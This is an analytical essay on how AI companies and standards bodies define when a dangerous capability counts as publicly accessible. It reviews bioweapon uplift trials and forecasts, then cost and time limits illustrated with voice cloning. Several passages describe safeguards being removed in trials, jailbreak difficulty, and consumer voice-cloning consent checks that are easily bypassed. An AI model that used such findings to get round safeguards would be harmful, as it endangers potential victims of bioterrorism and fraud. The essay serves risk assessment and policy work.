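*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a model to estimate that about 89,000 people could engineer viruses without advanced AI help, and that 981,000 could if AI systems could coach people well in both laboratory work and attack planning. The estimated annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

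These figures assume no new precautions. If only 1% of the 892,000 newly able people could get past a model's safeguards, the total would rise by about 8,900 people, or 10%, instead of rising to 11 times the original number. This assumes that skill at biology doesn't help anyone get past the safeguards. The forecast therefore depends heavily on access, even when the AI's abilities stay the same.

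A later survey by the institute used a condition that researchers can measure. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters how the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 would depend on the results of a laboratory trial with novices. The median forecast was 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices with AI succeeded at the main tasks, compared with 5% of those without it, and 1.3% if 50% of novices with AI succeeded.

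A trial is much easier to check than a claim about half of all non-experts. However, the organisers supplied the participants' AI models and had the biosecurity safeguards removed from some of those models. The result therefore measures what novices can do once they have such a model, and it would stay the same if every company tightened its safeguards or published its weights.

The forecasters also disagreed widely before they knew the original trial's result. A quarter of them put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The question about 2028 will be easy to resolve, but the answer won't do much to settle the disagreement. If no such outbreak occurs that year, as is likely, a forecast of 0.3% will have given that outcome a probability of 99.7%, and a forecast of 1.25% a probability of 98.75%.

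## Skill: what a novice can do with a model

Several AI companies base their biological weapons thresholds on whether a model could help a novice, meaning a person without specialist training in the task. A novice could be an accountant, a software engineer or a biology student, and a model that helps one of them may not help the others. Their chances of success also depend on what else they have, such as a laboratory, free time or someone to ask.

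### Who counts as a novice

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices enough help to create known threats. The framework defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and OpenAI measures the help against the tools that existed in 2021. A "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, models that enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the EU, defines a novice the same way.

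The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". A computing degree seems to qualify, whereas OpenAI's word "relevant" might exclude it. Anthropic's separate threshold for new weapons concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. A model crosses it if the team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern".

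Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, includes a threshold for models that help "low to medium resourced actors" in ways that add expected harm on a severe scale. The threshold classifies people by resources instead of skill. Applying it also requires an estimate of harm. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind describes such estimates as highly uncertain because there is so little historical data.

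The table applies the three descriptions to some invented people, taking "resources" to mean money and equipment.

| Who the model helps | OpenAI's novice | Anthropic's basic technical background | Google's low to medium resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accountant with no science since school and $5,000 | No | No | Yes |
| A software engineer with a computing degree and $5,000 | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
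| A third-year biology student with $5,000 | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| A virologist with a PhD and $5,000 | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| A group of recent PhDs with $5 million | Probably not | No, but the threshold for new weapons may apply | Probably not |

The virologist has much more than a basic technical background, and is hard to classify because "basic" could be a minimum or a maximum.

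News reports tend to use looser language. Fortune (2025) said OpenAI was worried about people with "limited scientific knowledge". That phrase, like "limited expertise", also fits the accountant, whom neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's definition covers.

A threshold that assumes less skill triggers later. Suppose that, of 100 million adults, one million have studied biology, ten million have another STEM degree and 89 million have neither. Models become good enough to help the biologists this year, the other STEM graduates next year, and everyone else two years after that. A company that reads "relevant" strictly has to act this year. A company that waits until a model can help people with no technical background acts three years later, when 100 million people could use the help instead of one million.

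A more exact definition would give both a minimum and a maximum. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives both for an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For biology, a participant had to have completed at least one college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related field such as genetics. Anatomy, nutrition and ecology didn't count. The maximum was an unfinished degree in biology or equivalent experience. This excluded anyone with a biology degree, whereas Anthropic gives a science degree as its example of a basic background.

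The definitions also leave out how often the novice has to succeed. If a model enables one biology student in 100 to make a weapon, has it enabled "anyone" with that background? Gupta and colleagues compared the main company frameworks and found that only Amazon's has a threshold that explicitly depends on whether a model lets people "reliably" produce and deploy a CBRN weapon.

Thresholds for hacking often don't specify who the model is helping. OpenAI's High threshold is about removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, and Google's is about the added harm. OpenAI comes closest to specifying a user in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where the middle tier for hacking covers substantial help to "small organizations".

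### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

From June to August 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public test of novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results.

Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. The rule didn't limit education, so a theoretical biologist with a PhD would have qualified, but 81% of the 153 participants were undergraduates. Half were in biological fields, about a third were in other STEM fields, and the rest were in the humanities or other subjects.

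Active Site randomly gave 77 of the 153 participants access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, to attempt five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together the tasks model the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants got objectives but no protocols, and had to work out which supplies to use.

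The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that models helped or hindered them.

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%). The result is decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

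Other measures favoured the models slightly:

- **Cell culture.** 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, which falls just short of statistical significance. Those with models also finished about six days sooner on average.
- **Intermediate steps.** Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the group with models reached 21 of them. For each task, the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.
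- **All tasks pooled.** A statistical model that combined the five tasks estimated that people with AI would succeed at a typical task 1.42 times as often. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both a modest reduction in success and more than a doubling.

Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after they saw how few people had finished, which makes it less convincing than a planned one. Still, all three measures point in the same direction, and a person who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen.

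Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but the heaviest users did no better at cell culture than the lightest. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The models also often gave wrong answers about molecular cloning, which a novice is unlikely to notice. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

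### What forecasters expected

Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the result was known, and it surprised most of them. The table shows the forecasters' median predictions for completing the core tasks.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
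| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the largest errors. They overestimated even novices without AI, expecting nearly a third to succeed using only the internet. This may be because experts forget how hard their work was to learn. But the group had only 17 people, and the differences between the groups of forecasters weren't statistically significant.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters reconsidered the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change is reasonable even though they had overestimated the success rate with AI by a factor of five, because the trial tested the models of mid-2025 and the question was about 2028. The question also covered outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents and trained attackers, not just novices.

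The forecasters expected little improvement in novices' results. Their median forecast was that 7% of the group with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models, rising to 11% in 2030. Forecasters had earlier expected AI to take much longer than it did to match virologists on a troubleshooting test. They underestimated what models know, but they have also overestimated what novices can do with them, and it is unclear which mistake they are more likely to make next.

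### Novices at a computer

Models make a much larger difference when the work is answering questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study for Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI, and SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, using either several AI models or only the internet, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

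Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that the novices had become better biologists.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so a participant would sometimes have done better by copying the model's answer. This is most likely because novices overruled correct answers or asked poor questions. The gap could close quickly as people get used to working with AI, even if the models don't change.

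"Novice" also meant something different in this study. Ten participants, from subjects such as English and philosophy, took the written and multiple-choice tests. The other 47, who had STEM backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks. Some participants were new to biology but had experience testing language models or writing prompts. Active Site, by contrast, gave its participants four hours of training in using models.

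The models had their usual safeguards, yet 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be used for harm as well as good. This is worrying, but the figure reflects participants' impressions of answering test questions, which safeguards may be right to allow. It does not show how many participants could have got help with a weapon. Most of the models also predate the stricter classifiers of 2026.

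### Earlier and later studies of planning

Two studies from 2024 also involved only desk work but found much less benefit from using a model. RAND, a research organisation, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a model. Gupta and colleagues report that RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students, with and without GPT-4, and found at most a mild improvement, which wasn't significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

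RAND's teams used models from the summer of 2023 with the normal safeguards, and refusals hindered them. OpenAI gave some of its participants a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. Since lifting the safeguards made so little difference, the models of the time were probably not very useful for this work. By mid-2025, the models in Zhang and colleagues' study were useful for it.

Amazon's newer and much larger study complicates this story. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 non-experts to write plans across the four kinds of weapon, some with an unreleased model and some with only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model. In biology the model gave no material uplift, even though the graders rated its instruction as expert-level in 19% of cases. It met the test for material uplift only in the radiological domain, where Amazon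 added safeguards and retested the model before wider release.

A model counted as giving material uplift only if, on at least one measure, it raised scores by a statistically significant amount of at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who wrote a new plan with it and for people who used it to revise an old one. A model found to give "no material uplift" can therefore still have given some real help, for example by greatly improving new plans but not old ones.

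Zhang and colleagues' participants could also choose among several models and were asked questions with definite answers, while Amazon's participants had one model and six hours to produce an entire plan. Evidently, people can answer hard questions about biology without being able to combine the answers into something that would work.

### What "access" meant in each study

An uplift study gives participants access to a model under conditions that may be quite different from those outside the study. Active Site's trial and Zhang and colleagues' study removed different barriers.

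| Barrier | Active Site's laboratory trial | Zhang and colleagues' computer study |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and materials | Removed: a stocked laboratory | Not needed |
| Cost | Removed: free models, hourly pay and a bonus | Removed: free models, and hourly pay for most people doing the written tests |
| Safeguards | Removed: safety classifiers off | Kept, but most people reported little difficulty |
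| Time | Kept: 156 hours over eight weeks, with no homework | Kept: up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Human help | Kept: no email, messaging or posting on forums | No tutor supplied |

Active Site's trial was in some ways easier than a real attack, because an attacker would have to find a laboratory, buy supplies without attracting attention and get past a model's safeguards. Participants also did the tasks separately, and some were simpler than they would be in practice. In other ways the trial was harder, because an attacker could take a year, study at night, hire a technician or send a plausible question to a professor. An attacker would probably also be more motivated than a student on an hourly wage.

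These differences have opposing effects, and nobody knows which matter more. In a commentary published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors says it is still unclear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world results. A trial's results depend on both the model's abilities and the participants' skill at using them. If other people later build better tools on top of the model, novices might succeed more often even though the model hasn't changed.

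A rough calculation shows how much the removed barriers could matter. Suppose a million novices seriously tried the core tasks. At the trial's rate of 5.2%, about 52,000 would succeed. If only one in 100 could get a suitable laboratory, the figure would fall to 520. If only one in ten of those could get past the safeguards, 52 would succeed with a model's help. (This assumes the barriers are independent, which they probably aren't.)

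But people who fail to get past the safeguards can still use the internet, and in the trial the internet alone worked just as well. At the internet-only success rate of 6.6%, about 660 people with laboratories would succeed without any model. Some novices with AI can complete these tasks, but the trial doesn't show that they succeed because of the AI. A definition based on what a novice can do with a model would count all of their successes, while OpenAI's "counterfactual assistance" would count only the additional successes that the model made possible.

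Active Site's result would stand even if every company changed its safeguards, but Zhang and colleagues would have to rerun their study because their participants used models with safeguards. A definition of public access that relies on a trial therefore needs to specify whether safeguards were on during that trial.

Checking such a definition is slow and fairly expensive. According to METR, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four leading models came out during the trial, and the results appeared about six months after it ended. Today's models are several generations newer, so the 5.2% figure describes what novices could do with AI in mid-2025 and probably understates what they can do now.

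### Trials with trained people

Companies have also tested people who already know a lot of biology. In OpenAI's 2024 study, access to GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the pattern is plausible because experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer.

Anthropic's trials have since found larger effects. Gupta and colleagues report that a 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts found no significant uplift. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, reports that PhD-level participants scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes a test of 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with a model averaged 64% of the available marks, against 37% for those with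 only the internet, a statistically significant difference. Graders didn't consider even the best plan fully workable.

The smaller gain in 2026 (1.7 times, compared with nearly 2 times in 2025) doesn't show that Mythos Preview was less helpful than Opus 4.5, because the trials used different people and marking schemes. A ratio also depends heavily on how well the control group does. If people without a model already score 60%, no model can double their score.

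In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a small trial with less expert participants, eight to ten in each group. Those with the model scored 2.53 times as high on a plan for acquiring biological weapons as those without it. Zhang and colleagues note that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards. With so few people, one unusually good or bad participant could have changed the ratio considerably.

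In all these trials, the experts produced a written answer or plan. If the contrast between Zhang and colleagues' study and Active Site's also holds for trained people, their gains in a laboratory would be smaller than in these trials. It may not hold, because a trained biologist already has the manual skills that the novices lacked. A trial could settle this, but METR points out in its commentary that experts are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define when the task is original research.

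### Do trained people matter more than novices?

Some biosecurity researchers think thresholds should focus on people with training, partly because experts can use a model's abilities before novices can. Help for experts is therefore an early warning of help for novices. If a company waits until novices succeed in a trial, its models may already have been helping experts for years.

Past attacks also seem to support this view. People with graduate degrees ran the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. US investigators concluded that a senior researcher at an army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. But these are only two cases, from a time when novices had no chance of making such weapons. If AI changes that, past attackers will be a poor guide to future ones.

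The main argument for focusing on novices is that there are many of them. Suppose a country has 100 million adults, of whom 50,000 have advanced training in biology, and one person in a million in each group would carry out a biological attack if they could. That makes about 100 willing novices, but only 0.05 willing experts, or one for every 20 countries of this size. If an expert has a 20% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks by experts is 0.01. Novices would match that if each had a one in 10,000 chance of success.

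Suppose a model doubles the experts' chance to 40% and raises the novices' chance to three in 10,000. Expected attacks rise by 0.01 from the experts and by 0.02 from the novices, even though almost every novice still fails.

No trial of a realistic size could detect such a change. At three successes in 10,000, an organiser would need more than 3,000 novices with AI to expect one success, and Active Site had 77. A trial can therefore find no uplift among novices and still miss the uplift that matters most. This is a problem for both sides, because the argument from numbers depends on success rates that nobody can measure.

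The argument also assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to attack. If experts were three times as likely, doubling their chance of success would add 0.03 expected attacks, more than the 0.02 added by novices. Studying biology probably doesn't make people violent, but a violent person may study it, and a group like Aum can recruit people who have already studied it. An expert's attack might also kill more people, which the number of attacks doesn't measure.

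Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for excluding experts from their study. One is that experts can already plan an attack, so including them would inflate the measured effect of the model. This isn't convincing, because a control group of experts without the model would show what they could do anyway. The better reason is that the test in most company frameworks is whether a model gives *new* people the ability to do harm. But the dispute is about whether that is the right test.

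Choosing between novices and experts also leaves out the many people in between, such as someone with a biology degree, some laboratory experience and a lot of practice with AI. There are far more of them than there are virologists, they are far more capable than Active Site's novices, and they may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge that a model could supply. They were too expert for Amazon's study and not expert enough for Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists.

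The tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* have a similar gap. The lowest tier includes models that give experts "minor uplift", the middle tier requires help for novices, and the top tier requires either a new kind of threat or a model that can do the work without people. A model that gave experts *major* help with a known weapon would fit none of these descriptions, although OpenAI could still use its judgement to put it in a higher tier.

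A late warning matters less if the company can still respond to it. METR's commentary proposes running large trials about twice a year, because a company can tighten a hosted model's safeguards if a trial later finds a problem. It adds that this doesn't work for irreversible releases. For a model with open weights, evidence that experts get substantial help may be the last useful warning, because by the time novices succeed in a trial, anyone who wants the model will already have a copy.

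## Cost and time, tested on voice cloning

A definition of public access can set its limit in money or time instead of skill. For example, a capability might count as public once anyone can use it for under $100, or within a day. Voice cloning software imitates a person's voice from a recording. It is a good test of such limits because it needs no laboratory, ordinary people can buy it, and scammers already use AI-generated voices to pose as relatives in distress.

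### What a cost limit covers

"Under $100" could refer to several amounts. As a made-up example, suppose a fraudster spends $500 on equipment, each attempt then costs 50 cents, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. If set-up costs *F*, each attempt costs *c*, and a share *p* of attempts succeed, the cost per success over *n* attempts is (*F* + *nc*)/(*np*).

| What the limit counts | Cost | Under $100? |
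|---|---|---|
| One attempt, without equipment | $0.50 | Yes |
| One success, including failed attempts but not equipment | $50 | Yes |
| The first success, including failed attempts and equipment | $550 | No |
| Each success over 10,000 attempts, including everything | $55 | Yes |

A definition also has to specify whose cost it means. Someone who already owns the equipment spends $500 less. A free trial costs the user nothing, although the provider pays for the computing. Someone using a stolen card also pays nothing. Kalshi's rule for Mythos avoids these questions by counting a public release at any subscription price.

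A more exact limit would be that a person who already owns a phone and a laptop can expect a first success for $100 or less, including any other equipment and all failed attempts, but not their own labour. Under this definition, the fraudster's cost is $50 if the $500 went on a laptop, and $550 if it went on special recording equipment.

### Working time and elapsed time

If the cost limit leaves out labour, a time limit is needed, but "within a week" is ambiguous too. The novices in Active Site's laboratory trial had 156 hours spread over eight weeks. That is six and a half days if the hours are counted continuously, which is within a week, but about four weeks of full-time work.

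Waiting adds elapsed time but hardly any work. Anthropic aims to review applications for Red Team Access in two weeks, and the applicant has nothing to do in that time. Working time is the better measure of the effort an attack takes, but elapsed time matters more if a provider or the police might step in before the attack is finished.

A time limit, like a cost limit, should treat learning a tool separately from using it again. Someone who needs 20 hours to learn a tool and five minutes for each later use would exceed a one-hour limit the first time but stay well within it after that.

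### Adding up the difficulty of an attack

Security evaluators have an established way of combining such factors. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluation manual for an international standard on the security of computer products, scores five things an attacker needs. The total is the "attack potential" required for an attack, so a low total means an easy attack.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
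| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks and 4 for a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 as the total rises from two months to six; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
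| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

The window of opportunity is how much access to the target the attack requires. "Easy" means the attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies of the product. A total of 0 to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High.

The table has no row for money, although very expensive equipment can count as bespoke. It also leaves out motivation, because motivation is hard to turn into a probability of attack.

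The manual works through an attack on a system with numeric passwords of four to six digits. The system's rules allow 5,026 four-digit passwords. An attacker who can try 60 an hour needs 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. The manual gives this attack one point in total, since a layman could carry it out within days using standard equipment.

The same scoring table applies to voice impersonation. Suppose a company's phone line accepts a customer's voice as proof of identity. One attacker has to build a voice synthesiser, and another uses a consumer product. The scores are illustrative.

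| Factor | Attacker builds a synthesiser | Attacker uses a consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two months: 7 | Under a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 18 (Moderate) | 1 (Basic) |

The phone line is equally secure in both columns, and the difference comes entirely from a tool that somebody else made. The manual accounts for this, noting that people sometimes create and freely distribute attack tools that need little expertise to use.

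Suppose the company also sends a code to the customer's phone, and the attacker has no way to get it. The window of opportunity is then "none", which has no numerical score because the attack fails however low the other scores are.

Apart from that case, any factor can make up for any other. An expert who needs a day scores 6 for time and expertise together, and a layman who needs two months scores 7. Such trade-offs are sometimes realistic, since expertise saves time, but the exact rates are a matter of judgement. According to the manual, its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies.

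The general table also doesn't separate finding an attack from repeating it. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from an industry standards body, compares it with a smartcard version that does. In the smartcard version, more than four months of work scores 6 points if needed to find the attack, but 10 if needed to repeat it. This separation makes sense for voice cloning too, because a synthesiser that took a year to build is a serious problem if the next thousand clones take a minute each.

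### Budgets in spoofing tests

Laboratories that test face recognition try to fool a system with photographs, masks and videos, and they limit spending on each type of attack according to the level of the test. *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison* (2022), from the testing company iBeta, gives the company's limits for the first two levels.

| Level | Materials budget per type of attack | Typical attacks | Share that may succeed |
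|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | Photographs, paper masks, short videos | 0% |
| 2 | $300 | Silicone, latex or resin masks, 3D animation software | 1% |

The limit applies to the set-up cost of materials, so it apparently leaves out the tester's labour. A Level 1 test of a complete system uses six types of attack and 360 attempts, so the materials cost at most $180, or 50 cents per attempt. At Level 2, with five types and 300 attempts, they cost at most $5 per attempt.

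Unidata's *iBeta Level 3 and the New Standards*, a company blog post, adds that Level 2 testers get two to four days to prepare each type of attack, including about 24 hours of hands-on work. iBeta has since introduced a Level 3 with longer preparation, custom-made tools and, according to Unidata, no fixed cost limit. Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness* reports that iBeta designed Level 3 partly in response to fraud with AI-generated faces.

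The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords, covers voices as well as faces. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) sorts attacks into three levels:

| Level | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Getting the victim's voice or face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day | Layman | Standard | Easy |
| B | Up to a week | Proficient | Standard or specialised | Moderate |
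| C | Longer | Expert | Specialised or bespoke | Difficult |

FIDO places an attack in Level B if any one of these factors reaches that level, rather than adding the factors up. An hour's work by a layman with a laptop is therefore still Level B if it requires a recording that is moderately hard to get.

FIDO puts cheap, readily available voice synthesisers at Level B and more sophisticated ones that need long, high-quality recordings at Level C. This already looks a little dated, because a layman can clone a voice in less than a day with a consumer product and standard equipment. The only remaining reason for Level B is the need for a recording, and many people have posted videos of themselves speaking. FIDO expects to revise the levels as knowledge of the attacks spreads. The line between B and C matters most because FIDO's certification tests don't include Level C attacks.

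### Six voice-cloning products

In March 2025 the US nonprofit Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a test of six voice-cloning products that cost $0 to $5 to use. The nonprofit found that four of the six companies didn't take basic steps to stop people from cloning a voice without permission.

| Product | Were a name and email address enough to open an account? | Check on the speaker's consent |
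|---|---|---|
| Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT | Yes | The user's own assurance |
| ElevenLabs | No | The user's own assurance |
| Descript | Yes | A recorded consent statement |
| Resemble AI | No | A recording made in real time |

Claburn, a reporter for The Register, provides the details of the accounts. The four weaker products only required the user to tick a box or make a similar declaration, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Consumer Reports easily got round Resemble AI's check, and NBC Miami describes Descript's as the only one that was somewhat effective.

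All six products cost $5 or less, so each makes voice cloning publicly accessible under a $100 limit. Descript and Lovo both fall under that limit, even though Descript makes it considerably harder to clone a stranger's voice.

For the public as a whole, that difference may not matter much, because anyone Descript turns away can use Lovo. If five companies adopted perfect consent checks and the sixth kept its tick box, a determined fraudster would be delayed by perhaps ten minutes. Consumer Reports wants companies to add technical checks on consent, and argues that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law. Enforcing that law against every provider would do more than persuading the most careful ones to add checks.

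Even a $5 charge can be useful, more because the user has to supply a payment card than because of the amount. The same is true of payment walls on image tools.

The six companies may have changed their checks since March 2025, but commercial cloning from public recordings was still possible after that. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) cloned the voices of 100 public figures from YouTube interviews and podcasts. They had ethics board approval and used Sonic 3, a commercial product from Cartesia. They also cloned ten more speakers with CosyVoice 2, an open-weight system. No provider can enforce a consent check on a model that runs on the user's own computer.

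### Do clones pass as real?

A cost limit needs a standard of quality, because a low price matters little if the clones are bad. Listener studies measure quality by testing whether people can tell that a voice is artificial and whether they think it belongs to the person it imitates.

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners thought a clone and a real recording came from the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan et al., 2025) tested clones made with cheap tools that need little input, and found that the clones could sound as human as real recordings.

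In Tang and Groh's study, 1,290 listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same speaker in 59% of responses. That is close to the 69% for two real recordings of one person from different occasions, and well above the 26% for recordings of two different people. On a scale where a different person is 0 and the real speaker is 100, the clone scores about 77.

Listeners hadn't recognised the speaker in 78% of all judgments. A mother knows her son's voice far better than a stranger knows an actor's, so a clone may be less likely to convince her than these figures suggest. But she may also be frightened and listening on a bad line, and unlike the study's listeners, she doesn't think she is taking part in an experiment.

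Scam calls can work without imitating anyone in particular. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 short scam-call clips to 22 people, eight recorded by humans and eight made with stock AI voices. The participants classified 37.5% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Most took six of the AI clips for human and five of the human clips for AI. With so few participants and just two AI voices, the exact figure is unreliable. An older study of 529 people, reviewed in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), found 73% accuracy in telling genuine speech from fake.

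Training may not soon help people detect AI voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners' brains responded differently to real and AI voices after a short course, but the listeners got no better at telling them apart.

The disagreement between these studies matters less for a cost limit than a large fall in price would. If a scam's success rate were proportional to the share of listeners fooled, raising that share from 59% to 80% would cut the cost per success by about a quarter, while a tenfold fall in price would cut it by 90%.

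### What the fraud figures can show

*AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) reports that the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI. *Scammers Are Weaponizing AI For Their Nefarious Goals* (Sohail, 2026) puts US losses to AI-related scams at close to $1 billion. Reported losses to scams of all kinds were a record $15.9 billion, according to Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026).

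None of these figures measures voice cloning. "AI-related" also covers fake videos, chatbots and AI-written messages. Investment scams involving AI cost Americans more than $632 million in 2025 (Chowdhury, 2026, *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million*). If Sohail's total includes that amount, these scams make up roughly two-thirds of it, and an investment scam can succeed without voice cloning.

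The figures also depend on what victims notice. A woman who still believes her grandson called won't mention AI in a complaint, if she files one at all. Another victim may blame AI for a call from a human impersonator. The number of complaints could therefore be higher or lower than the number of AI scams, and the most convincing clones are probably the most undercounted.

The figures also don't measure the effect of cheaper voice cloning. Fraudsters posed as relatives on the phone long before they could clone a voice, and some of those who now use AI would have stolen the money without it. Estimating the effect would require comparing similar scams with and without cheap cloning.

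### How a price limit goes out of date

Suppose a capability costs *C* today and its price falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*r*<sup>*t*</sup>. Setting this equal to a limit *T* and solving for *t* gives the time until the price reaches the limit:

*t* = ln(*C*/*T*) / ln(*r*)

If a capability costs $10,000, the limit is $100 and the price falls tenfold each year, the price reaches the limit in *t* = ln(100)/ln(10) = 2 years. It takes 6.6 years if the price halves each year, and 11.4 years if it falls by a third each year.

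A company that needs a year to build safeguards has to start at least a year before the price reaches the $100 limit. If the price falls tenfold each year, the company should start when the capability costs $1,000, but if the price only halves each year, it can wait until the capability costs $200.

The formula also works for past prices. If a voice clone cost $5 in March 2025, the price of cloning at that quality fell to $100 in late 2023 if prices had been falling tenfold a year, or in late 2020 if they had been halving each year.

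Consumer Reports' prices come from a single test, so we can't tell from them which rate is more accurate. Measuring *r* requires prices for the same quality at two different dates, and list prices are a poor guide to this. A subscription can stay at $5 for years while its clones go from robotic to convincing, which means the price of a *convincing* clone has fallen sharply. The formula also doesn't work for a free product, because a constant rate of decline never brings a price to zero.

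The time needed to bypass a model's safeguards can also rise. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed more than 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for one model as for another released six months earlier, so a forecast that this time would steadily fall would have been badly wrong.

A fixed budget also covers more attacks as prices fall. In 2022, iBeta's $30 budget covered a photograph or a paper mask. If the price of a software attack falls tenfold in a year, an attack that needed the $300 budget fits the $30 one a year later. A system that passed Level 1 in 2022 would then not have been tested against everything $30 can buy now. Retesting would fix this, as would defining the level by a list of current attacks, but someone would have to keep the list up to date.

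### When cost tracks misuse

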